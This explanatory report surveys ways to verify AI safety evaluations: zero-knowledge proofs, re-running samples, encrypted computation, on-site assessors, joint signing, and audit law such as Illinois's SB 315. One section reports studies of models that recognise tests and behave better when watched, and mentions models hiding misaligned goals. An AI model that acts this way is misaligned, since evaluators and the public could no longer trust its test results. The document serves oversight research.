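An assessor can split the test questions between the developer's own data centre and a neutral cloud. The run in the developer's data centre puts only its share of the questions at risk, because the model's weights are already there. The run in the cloud puts the weights at some risk, but the developer cannot easily forge its score. If the two scores differ by more than chance would explain, the assessor should trust the cloud score more.

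## Ways to verify an assessment without trusting a chip

Anyone who steals an Intel attestation key can certify a test that never took place, and no update will fix this on servers already in use. An assessor who can't accept that risk can use mathematical proofs, repeated runs, encrypted computation or human supervision instead. Each of these requires trust in something other than the chip, and the cryptographic ones add far more to a large model's running time than a TEE, which adds a few percent.

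### Turning a model into equations

A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model gave a particular answer without revealing the model's weights. The developer first expresses the model's calculations as equations between whole numbers. Most of these calculations are matrix multiplications. If *X* holds a layer's inputs and *W* its weights, the output *Y* must equal *XW*.

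Checking every multiplication would be slow. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, uses a shortcut from an earlier system that compares both sides at a random number *z*. For matrices with two rows and two columns, the equation is

*Y*₀₀ + *zY*₀₁ + *z*²*Y*₁₀ + *z*³*Y*₁₁ = (*X*₀₀ + *z*²*X*₁₀)(*W*₀₀ + *zW*₀₁) + (*X*₀₁ + *z*²*X*₁₁)(*W*₁₀ + *zW*₁₁).

Suppose *X* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *W* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Then *Y* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With *z* = 10, the left side is 19 + 220 + 4,300 + 50,000 = 54,539, and the right side is 301 × 65 + 402 × 87 = 54,539. If the developer changes the 50 to 51, the left side becomes 55,539 and the check fails. A false *Y* can pass for a few values of *z*, but real systems choose *z* from such a large range that this almost never happens. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the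 shortcut cuts the number of constraints from about a billion to about two million.

Other steps need different equations. To prove that the square root of 30, rounded down, is 5, the developer only has to show that 5² ≤ 30 < 6². For more complicated functions, the developer shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

The developer must commit to the weights and the intermediate results before it learns *z*, or it could invent a false *Y* that fits that one value. In practice, the developer's software calculates *z* from a hash of the commitments, so no verifier has to send it. The verifier then checks that the equations hold and that the commitment to the weights matches the one the developer published earlier. The verifier never sees the weights, and it trusts only the cryptography and the checking software.

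### The first verifiable evaluations

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies zero-knowledge proofs to test results. The developer proves each answer separately, and every proof includes a hash of the model's weights, so readers can check that the same model gave all the answers. The developer can publish all of these proofs, or add another proof that counts the correct answers and reveals only the total.

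The method can also check that the product uses the certified model. A user who doubts an answer can challenge the developer to prove that the model with the certified hash produced it. If users challenge answers at random, the developer doesn't have to prove every answer but risks being caught whenever it substitutes another model.

The largest language model in these experiments was a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 parameters. Proving a single inference, which yields one token, required a 219-gigabyte key and took 46 minutes. At that speed, one machine would need 16 days to prove 500 one-token answers. Verifying a single proof took 2.7 seconds.

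### The largest models proved by 2026

Later systems are much faster. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published figures and finds proving times of roughly 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. Only two of these systems have published times for an ordinary run without a proof, and proving was 10 to 1,000 times slower.

The largest model with a reported proving speed is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that Anthropic's FlashProve generated proofs for it on one H100. FlashProve hides the weights, processes about 111 tokens per second and produces a proof of about 18.8 megabytes per request. At that speed, 500 requests of 1,024 tokens each would take 77 minutes and produce 9.4 gigabytes of proofs.

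By default, however, each FlashProve proof checks only one token, the one that follows the text in the request. That is enough for a multiple-choice test, but 500 written answers of 300 tokens each would require 150,000 proofs, which would take 16 days. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer, but it accepts some tokens that were not the model's first choice. A truncated answer also passes as a complete one, so a developer could cut off the dangerous part of a reply and still prove the rest.

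Solberg's own system, Sable, proves the whole reply, including the rule for when the reply ends. On a single Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 running Qwen2.5-32B, it took 92.5 seconds to prove a sequence of 4,096 tokens and 253 seconds to prove four such sequences together. A test of 500 prompts, with up to 4,096 tokens for each prompt and its answer, would need 125 groups of four.

| | One group of four | 500 prompts |
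|---|---|---|
| Proving time | 253 s | 8.8 hours |
| Proof size | 239 MiB | 29 GiB |
| Verification on one processor core | 26.8 s | 56 minutes |
| GPU cost, at the price Solberg assumes | About 18 cents | About $22 |

An assessor would easily have the resources for this, but Sable is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, and he recommends the system for open-weight models. Anyone with a suitable GPU can rerun a test on an open model, and Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the answers. Sable mainly benefits readers who lack the hardware to run the model.

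Wang says his framework can support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, but supporting a model's operations does not show that the framework can prove a complete answer from it.

#### What the proofs leave exposed

Zero-knowledge proofs protect the developer's secrets better than the assessor's. The developer sees the assessor's questions because it has to run the model on them to create the proof. If a second model grades the answers, someone has to prove that the grading was done correctly too, which takes more computation.

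The proved model also differs slightly from the ordinary one, because Sable and FlashProve replace the usual decimal arithmetic with whole numbers. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 81.8% on general knowledge, compared with 83.2% for the original, and its top-ranked next token differed at 13.7% of positions in a text. As with compressed models, a safety score for one version does not automatically apply to the other. The developer would have to offer users the whole-number version or test both.

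### Re-running a random sample

Repeating part of a test is much cheaper than proving all of it. The developer first commits to every prompt, setting, answer and grade, for instance by publishing the root of a Merkle tree. The verifier then picks items at random and runs them again. If a fraction *f* of the items is false and the verifier checks *m* of them, the chance of finding at least one false item is

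1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*.

With *f* = 1% and *m* = 300, this is 95%, the same as for the declared jobs in a data centre, whether the test has 10,000 items or a million. As with registered runs, the random choice must come after the commitment.

Repeating a sample of the items is less useful for small tests. Suppose a model gives 12 unsafe answers in 500, and the developer alters three of them to get below a limit of 2%. If the verifier repeats 50 items chosen at random, it has only a 27% chance of finding an altered one. Repeating 300 raises this to 94%, but the verifier might as well then repeat the whole test.

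The verifier has to be able to run the model, which brings back the problem of secret weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that the verifier needs the random seed and the full text the model received, including hidden instructions. Customers of closed models have none of these. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests repeating declared work in a data centre that all parties trust, so that the weights never reach the other side's machines.

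Sampling can also reduce the computation that cryptographic checks require. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only randomly chosen layers of a model's computation. Its largest trial was a single run with Llama-2-70B. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to all the model's intermediate values and reveals only a small selection. Verification took about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM, an earlier zero-knowledge system. zkLLM also needed 388 seconds to prove an inference by Llama-2-7B. The faster method includes some of the model's weights in each proof, which a developer with a closed model may not accept.

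#### Why honest runs disagree

An exact comparison can fail even if everyone is honest, because of the rounding differences mentioned earlier. If a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. From right to left, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. On a GPU, the order of addition depends on the software and on how many requests the GPU handles at once. A tiny difference can change which token the model ranks highest, and every later token may then change too.

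Sable's version uses whole-number arithmetic, so a verifier with the weights could repeat a test and expect identical answers, without any proof. For ordinary models, the verifier has to accept small differences. Solberg describes TOPLOC, a method that records features of the model's intermediate numbers. A verifier who has the model can then repeat the calculation and check whether its own numbers are close enough. A close match is statistical evidence that the claimed computation took place.

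Song tested such tolerances on five models and 1.85 million blocks of calculation, and no honest run exceeded the permitted error. When Song quantized all the matrix multiplications, blocks accounting for 68% of the compute exceeded it. Five random checks would miss a change that large about 0.3% of the time.

Allowing for rounding errors is easier to justify than allowing false tokens. FlashProve-Next uses these checks in its own proofs, and its default settings guarantee detection only if at least half of an answer's tokens break the rule for choosing them. A developer could replace the first few words of a dangerous answer with the start of a refusal, and the model would probably complete the refusal, so nearly all the tokens would follow the rule. Song explicitly excludes small changes of this kind from the guarantee, so the method is better suited to customers checking that they got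 the right model than to safety tests.

### Computing on hidden data

With homomorphic encryption, a computer can add and multiply encrypted numbers, and only the holder of the key can decrypt the result. An assessor could send encrypted questions to the developer, who would run the model on them and return encrypted answers without being able to read the questions or answers. This protects the questions even if the developer controls every chip, which no TEE can guarantee.

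But each encrypted number takes much more space than the original, and each multiplication adds noise that the computer eventually has to remove with more long calculations. A language model performs billions of multiplications for every token. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell judged the technique far from ready for modern language models. Encryption also doesn't show which model the developer ran, so the assessor would need a separate proof of that.

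Secure multi-party computation splits each number between two or more computers. To share the number 7, one computer could hold 52 and the other −45. Each share is random and reveals nothing without the other. Each computer can add its shares on its own, but the computers have to exchange messages to multiply shared numbers. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) identifies this communication as a large part of the overhead.

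At the speed Rajore and colleagues measured for Llama-2 7B, generating 500 answers of 300 tokens each would take about three weeks and move nearly 6 petabytes of data, because every token needs another pass through the model. Generating 500 one-token answers would take less than two hours, which is practical for a multiple-choice test of a small model. The fastest methods rely on both sides following the protocol, so a dishonest side could still falsify the result.

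### Assessors on site

An assessor who works in the developer's building can hash the weights with its own software, watch the machine load them and take the test questions away afterwards. This gives the assessor's signature a much firmer basis than access over the internet would. Readers still have to trust the assessor, who has to trust that the computer does what it appears to do.

Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site assessment to remote testing because it gives the developer full control over access to its model, but they considered it unworkable on an international scale in 2025. AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and governments may fear that foreign inspectors are spies. Tlaie and Farrell suggest starting with voluntary visits. Contracts can set penalties for leaks, and assessors can train staff to handle confidential material, as financial auditors do. Tlaie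 and Farrell warn that confidentiality rules must not silence whistleblowers.

Scher and Thiergart also argue that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. Inspectors can count chips and install cameras. Interviews and whistleblower programmes can reveal what no test of the declared model would show, such as a second model the developer never mentioned.

### A neutral facility

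In neutral-site testing, the developer and the assessor both bring their secrets to a data centre that neither controls, and its operator runs the test. The computing costs little more than an ordinary run, but both sides have to trust the operator not to leak or alter anything. Scher and Thiergart call a computing facility that rival states both trust "a tall order".

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, likewise think it would be extremely difficult to find a third party that all major powers trust. They propose building one in hardware by adding an open-source processor to each AI chip, inside a key-erasing case like the one described earlier. This would still mean trusting a chip, though one with a public design. A company and a national regulator can find a trusted third party more easily than two rival states can, because they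 can hire an independent laboratory and hold it to a contract.

### Several assessors signing jointly

A certificate can also require signatures from several assessors. Suppose five assessors check the same record, and each has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt. If readers accept any three signatures, the chance that enough of them are corrupt to certify a false score is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single assessor. Requiring all five would make a false certificate even less likely, but there would be a 41% chance that at least one assessor is corrupt and could block a true one.

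This calculation covers only corrupt assessors. If all five watch the same machine and the developer has loaded the wrong model, they will honestly sign the same false result. At least some of them should therefore hash the weights or repeat part of the test independently. As with tests on several TEEs, sharing the secrets more widely adds a risk of leaks, so some assessors might check only the record and the procedure.

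### The options compared

When the model is open and the test is public, rerunning the test is the cheapest check and requires the least trust. Verification is harder when both the weights and the questions are secret. For large models, the realistic choices are then a TEE, a neutral facility or both.

| Method | What readers must trust | Secrecy | Cost | Largest model demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
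| TEE | Chip maker, enclave software and whoever has physical access | Weights and questions, unless someone breaks the hardware | A few percent more computing for large models | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with secrets on both sides |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Cryptography and the proof software | Weights, but the developer sees the questions | Roughly 10 to 1,000 times an ordinary run | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters |
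| Re-running a sample | The verifier, and the random choice of items | None from the verifier | The repeated share of the test | Any model the verifier can run |
| Homomorphic encryption | Cryptography, plus separate evidence of which model ran | Questions and answers | Too slow for modern language models, according to Tlaie and Farrell | No large language model in the studies discussed here |
| Multi-party computation | Both sides to follow the protocol, in the fastest versions | Weights and questions | More than 200 times an ordinary run for Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 7B |
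| Assessors on site | The assessors and the developer's machine | Depends on contracts and supervision | Staff time and travel | Any model the developer can run |
| Neutral facility | The operator | Weights and questions, except from the operator | An ordinary run plus security | Any model the facility can run |
| Joint signing | Enough of the assessors, and the machine they watched | Weaker with each assessor who sees the secrets | Several assessors' fees | No limit from the signatures |

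## What a genuine certificate leaves unproven

Suppose that the hardware is sound, nobody has stolen a key, and every signature is valid. The invented certificate from earlier then proves that the checker with measurement 91f3… tested the model with hash 7c1e… and returned a count. Say the count is zero unsafe answers in 500. To conclude that the model is safe, a reader still has to accept several other claims:

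- The model would rarely fail on other prompts of the same kind.
- The prompts and the grading capture the harm that worries the reader.
- The model behaves in use as it did in the test.
- Nothing outside the test, such as poor security at the company, makes the model dangerous.
- Somebody competent and independent chose the test and approved the checker.

### No failures in 500 answers

If a model gives unsafe answers to a share *p* of prompts, the chance that *n* answers contain no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

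(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, and so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With *n* = 500, the bound is 0.6%, so a perfect score is compatible with 6,000 unsafe answers in a million. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, the assessor would need 300,000 answers without a failure. At the speed of Chantasantitam and colleagues' translation trial, that would take 200 hours on one H100.

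The bound assumes that the prompts are independent and the grading is accurate. If the test consists of 50 questions, each worded ten ways, and the model treats all ten versions alike, the assessor has only 50 independent trials and the bound rises to 6%. If the judge misses half of the unsafe answers, the bound for 500 independent prompts doubles to 1.2%.

People who want a harmful answer also don't pick their prompts at random. A model that fails on 0.5% of prompts has an 8% chance of passing a 500-prompt test without a failure. Someone who tries 500 different wordings has a 92% chance of at least one success. A measure of how much effort an attacker needs would be more useful for assessing deliberate misuse.

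### What the test measures

The hash b902… lets readers confirm that nobody swapped the questions, but it doesn't show that the test is any good. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors check two kinds of validity. A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure, and ecological validity if its conditions resemble real use. A good score on ToxicChat is weak evidence of whether a model can help plan a cyberattack. A test made of short chats can also miss what the same model does as an agent that works with tools for hours.

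A low score on a test for dangerous skills may only mean that the assessor didn't try hard enough. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw out a model's full abilities, test versions without safety guardrails to estimate the worst case, and make serious attempts to break the safeguards. A certificate for such a test should therefore describe how the assessor tried to get the model to succeed.

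### Models that recognise a test

Even a large and well-chosen test misleads if the model recognises it and behaves differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model read 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and answered up to five questions about where each record came from.

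The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing gives 0.5. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. The ratings of real conversations also depended on which model had written them, a weakness in the measurement that the researchers partly corrected.

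A model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model about a test does not reveal whether it recognised the test while answering. Reading the model's answers does not settle this either. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six open models and found an internal signal in each that separated test prompts from ordinary conversations. Yet a judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would show awareness.

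The evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests, and another in which stated awareness had little effect. But Li and colleagues cite experiments that changed safety-relevant behaviour by strengthening or suppressing the internal signal of recognition. A model that recognises a test may also behave worse, if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

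Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. A forum post, *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, names Apollo Research as the evaluator in what appears to be the same case.

A signature cannot expose this behaviour because the weights, and therefore the hash, are the same in the test and in use. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of ordinary requests but only 0.1% of those it takes for a test, and it recognises 80% of test prompts. The test will show

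0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.08%,

or about a fifth of the true rate. A larger test would only measure the 1.08% more precisely.

Running a test in an enclave might make it easier to recognise, since a sealed machine without a network gives an agent a strong clue that it is being tested. This is a conjecture, but assessors could check it with EvalDetectBench, which also measures how detectable a particular test is. They could publish the test's detectability with the score and replace the prompts that models spot most easily.

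### Assessment that no program performs

Experts improvise attacks, interview staff and inspect how a company guards its weights. Some also review the company's own arguments. For example, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its assessment, which included simulated scenarios, monitoring of pilot use and external testing. An enclave cannot judge whether the evidence supports that claim.

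Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of one model can still give a false picture of the company. Developers also run internal research models, early versions for partners and tools with wider permissions than the public product. A certificate for the best-behaved model provides no information about the others. A company may also protect its public API well but its stored weights badly, so a thief could steal the weights and use them without any of the safeguards the assessor tested.

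Signatures are still useful in this work. An expert can sign a written finding, and a key certificate can link the key to the expert's name. A transparency log can show that the finding existed before the developer released the model, which a date typed on the document cannot. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors fix their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results, and a log entry would date that plan. After an interview with an employee, both sides can sign the hash of the transcript so that neither can alter it later, but the signatures don't show whether the employee told the truth.

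#### Signing a report that the public sees only in part

Developers usually publish audit reports with passages removed, so readers can't tell whether the remaining text is what the auditor wrote. The auditor can solve this by hashing each paragraph together with its own secret random number, joining the hashes in a Merkle tree and signing the root. To remove a paragraph, the developer publishes its hash in place of the text. Readers can still recompute the root, so they know the rest is unaltered and can see where paragraphs are missing.

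The random numbers keep readers from using a hash to work out a short deleted passage, but the method does not stop a developer from deleting the worst findings. Brundage and colleagues suggest that arbitrators, or eventually a standards body, settle disputes about what a company may remove.

### Who approves the checker, and who pays

Somebody has to decide whether the program behind 91f3… is an acceptable checker. If developers can choose among several approved checkers, they have a reason to pick the most lenient, just as companies in other industries look for lenient auditors. Jin and colleagues leave the choice of good guardrails to the research community, and expect most casual users to trust its judgement without examining the code. That may work for open-source filters, but the research community cannot be fined or lose its licence for approving a bad checker.

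Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. It would set standards, inspect auditors' work and revoke accreditation. Tlaie and Farrell propose that national authorities, such as AI safety institutes, accredit outside evaluators. Either body could also publish the list of approved measurements. Its staff would need to read the checkers' code and judge the tests, and few people can do both.

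Brundage and colleagues consider the usual rule that an auditor's fee must not depend on the result too weak, because an auditor may still hope for the next contract. Rules in other fields treat a client as a threat to independence when it supplies more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. There are so few frontier developers that an AI auditor could hardly stay below such a limit without other kinds of work. They ask for payment models that avoid direct dependence on the audited company, but do not settle on one. Brundage works for AVERI, the non-profit that took part in Double Blind Evals, and several other contributors work for organisations that assess AI, so the proposal's call for more auditing comes partly from people who would do it.

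A genuine certificate also leaves open who is liable when an assessment is wrong. An auditor has far less money than the developers it examines, and might refuse the riskiest models for fear of a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues favour limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as either the auditor or the developer remains liable for harm. Attestation adds more parties who could be at fault, including the chip maker, the checker's programmers and whoever approved the checker's measurement. A certificate helps to trace an error by showing exactly which checker ran and which other results it produced, but contracts or laws have to determine beforehand who compensates the people harmed.

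### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify, from AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) to AAL-4. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | Part played by technical verification | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; API access and some internal information | Little; auditors mostly accept the company's statements | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
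| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to internals, documents and staff | Statistical fingerprints to check that the audited model is the one in use | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models | Logs and records of computing with cryptographic proof of origin | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
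| AAL-4 | Continuous; several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs and destructive testing of sample chips | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-4 infeasible but thought it might be ready in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

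Attestation comes last in this scheme because it mainly guards against deliberate deception. Negligence is easier to find, and an AAL-2 auditor can detect it by repeating some of the company's own tests and interviewing its staff. A signed test result therefore doesn't raise an assessment to AAL-4. If an assessor runs one automated test for an hour and never speaks to anyone at the company, the assessment is AAL-1 at best, even if the certificate is a very reliable record of it.

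Assessors can still use attestation before the rest of AAL-4 is ready. Brundage and colleagues wrote that secure enclaves had so far worked only for small, non-production models. Double Blind Evals has since used one for a commercial Google model, in a project that didn't examine the company's governance or other systems. Assessors can run such a test at any level when secrecy would otherwise prevent it.

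### What laws and pledges ask of outside assessors

In the United States, Illinois has gone furthest. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. From 2028, it requires large developers of frontier models to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A developer is large if its annual revenue is above $500 million, and a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

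The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and follow generally accepted auditing standards. In the report, the auditor states whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, explains any deviations and recommends improvements. The auditor does not have to certify that a model is safe. Developers that skip the audit risk a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

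The law gives auditors better access to evidence than it gives the state. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, says developers must give auditors all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions. But DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, notes no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit report. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years. If the auditor had signed the report paragraph by paragraph, a court that later obtained the full text could confirm that nobody had changed it.

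None of the duties these firms describe requires attested test results. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, developers must publish their summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format to make claims about models easier to verify. That format lets software read the figures but does not prove they are true. Attested results could still become part of the auditing standards if auditors come to regard them as good practice.

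Other rules require less. Cooley (2026) reports that neither California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act nor New York's RAISE Act requires an independent audit. In July 2026, DLA Piper called the Illinois law the only U.S. AI law with such a requirement, though the firm cited a federal discussion draft as a sign of interest elsewhere. The European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for qualified outsiders to evaluate signatories' models that pose systemic risks, with some exceptions.

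In September 2026, the news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to embedded third-party evaluators and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to do the same. Brundage and colleagues describe embedded auditors as people with about the same access to information as ordinary employees, an arrangement the United States already uses for large financial institutions and nuclear power plants. An embedded evaluator might hear about an undeclared model or a rushed release, which no certificate would show. But outsiders would have to take the evaluator's word for it, while they could check an attested test result themselves.

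### Better access or undeserved authority

Supporters of attestation argue that it allows independent assessment where secrecy would otherwise prevent it. It also weakens a developer's most respectable reason for refusing access, the risk of leaked weights. Tlaie and Farrell argue against waiting until the infrastructure for mandatory outside assessment exists, because the delay would allow poor practices to become entrenched.

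A valid signature may make a weak test look authoritative. Jin and colleagues raise a similar concern about proofs of guardrails. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise, and note that auditors tend to examine what is easiest to read instead of what matters most for risk. Automated tests with hashes and signatures are very easy to read, so a regulator with a limited budget might be tempted to collect certificates and drop the interviews.

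This second risk seems greatest when the test is public and the model is open, because the certificate adds little except an official look. Attestation adds much more to a demanding private test that the developer would otherwise have refused. In both cases, careful wording on the certificate can limit the harm. "Certified safe" would be indefensible for the invented model. A fair summary would state that the model gave no unsafe answers to 500 toxicity prompts, that a failure rate of up to 0.6% on similar prompts remains plausible, and that nobody tested it for dangerous skills or examined the company's security.
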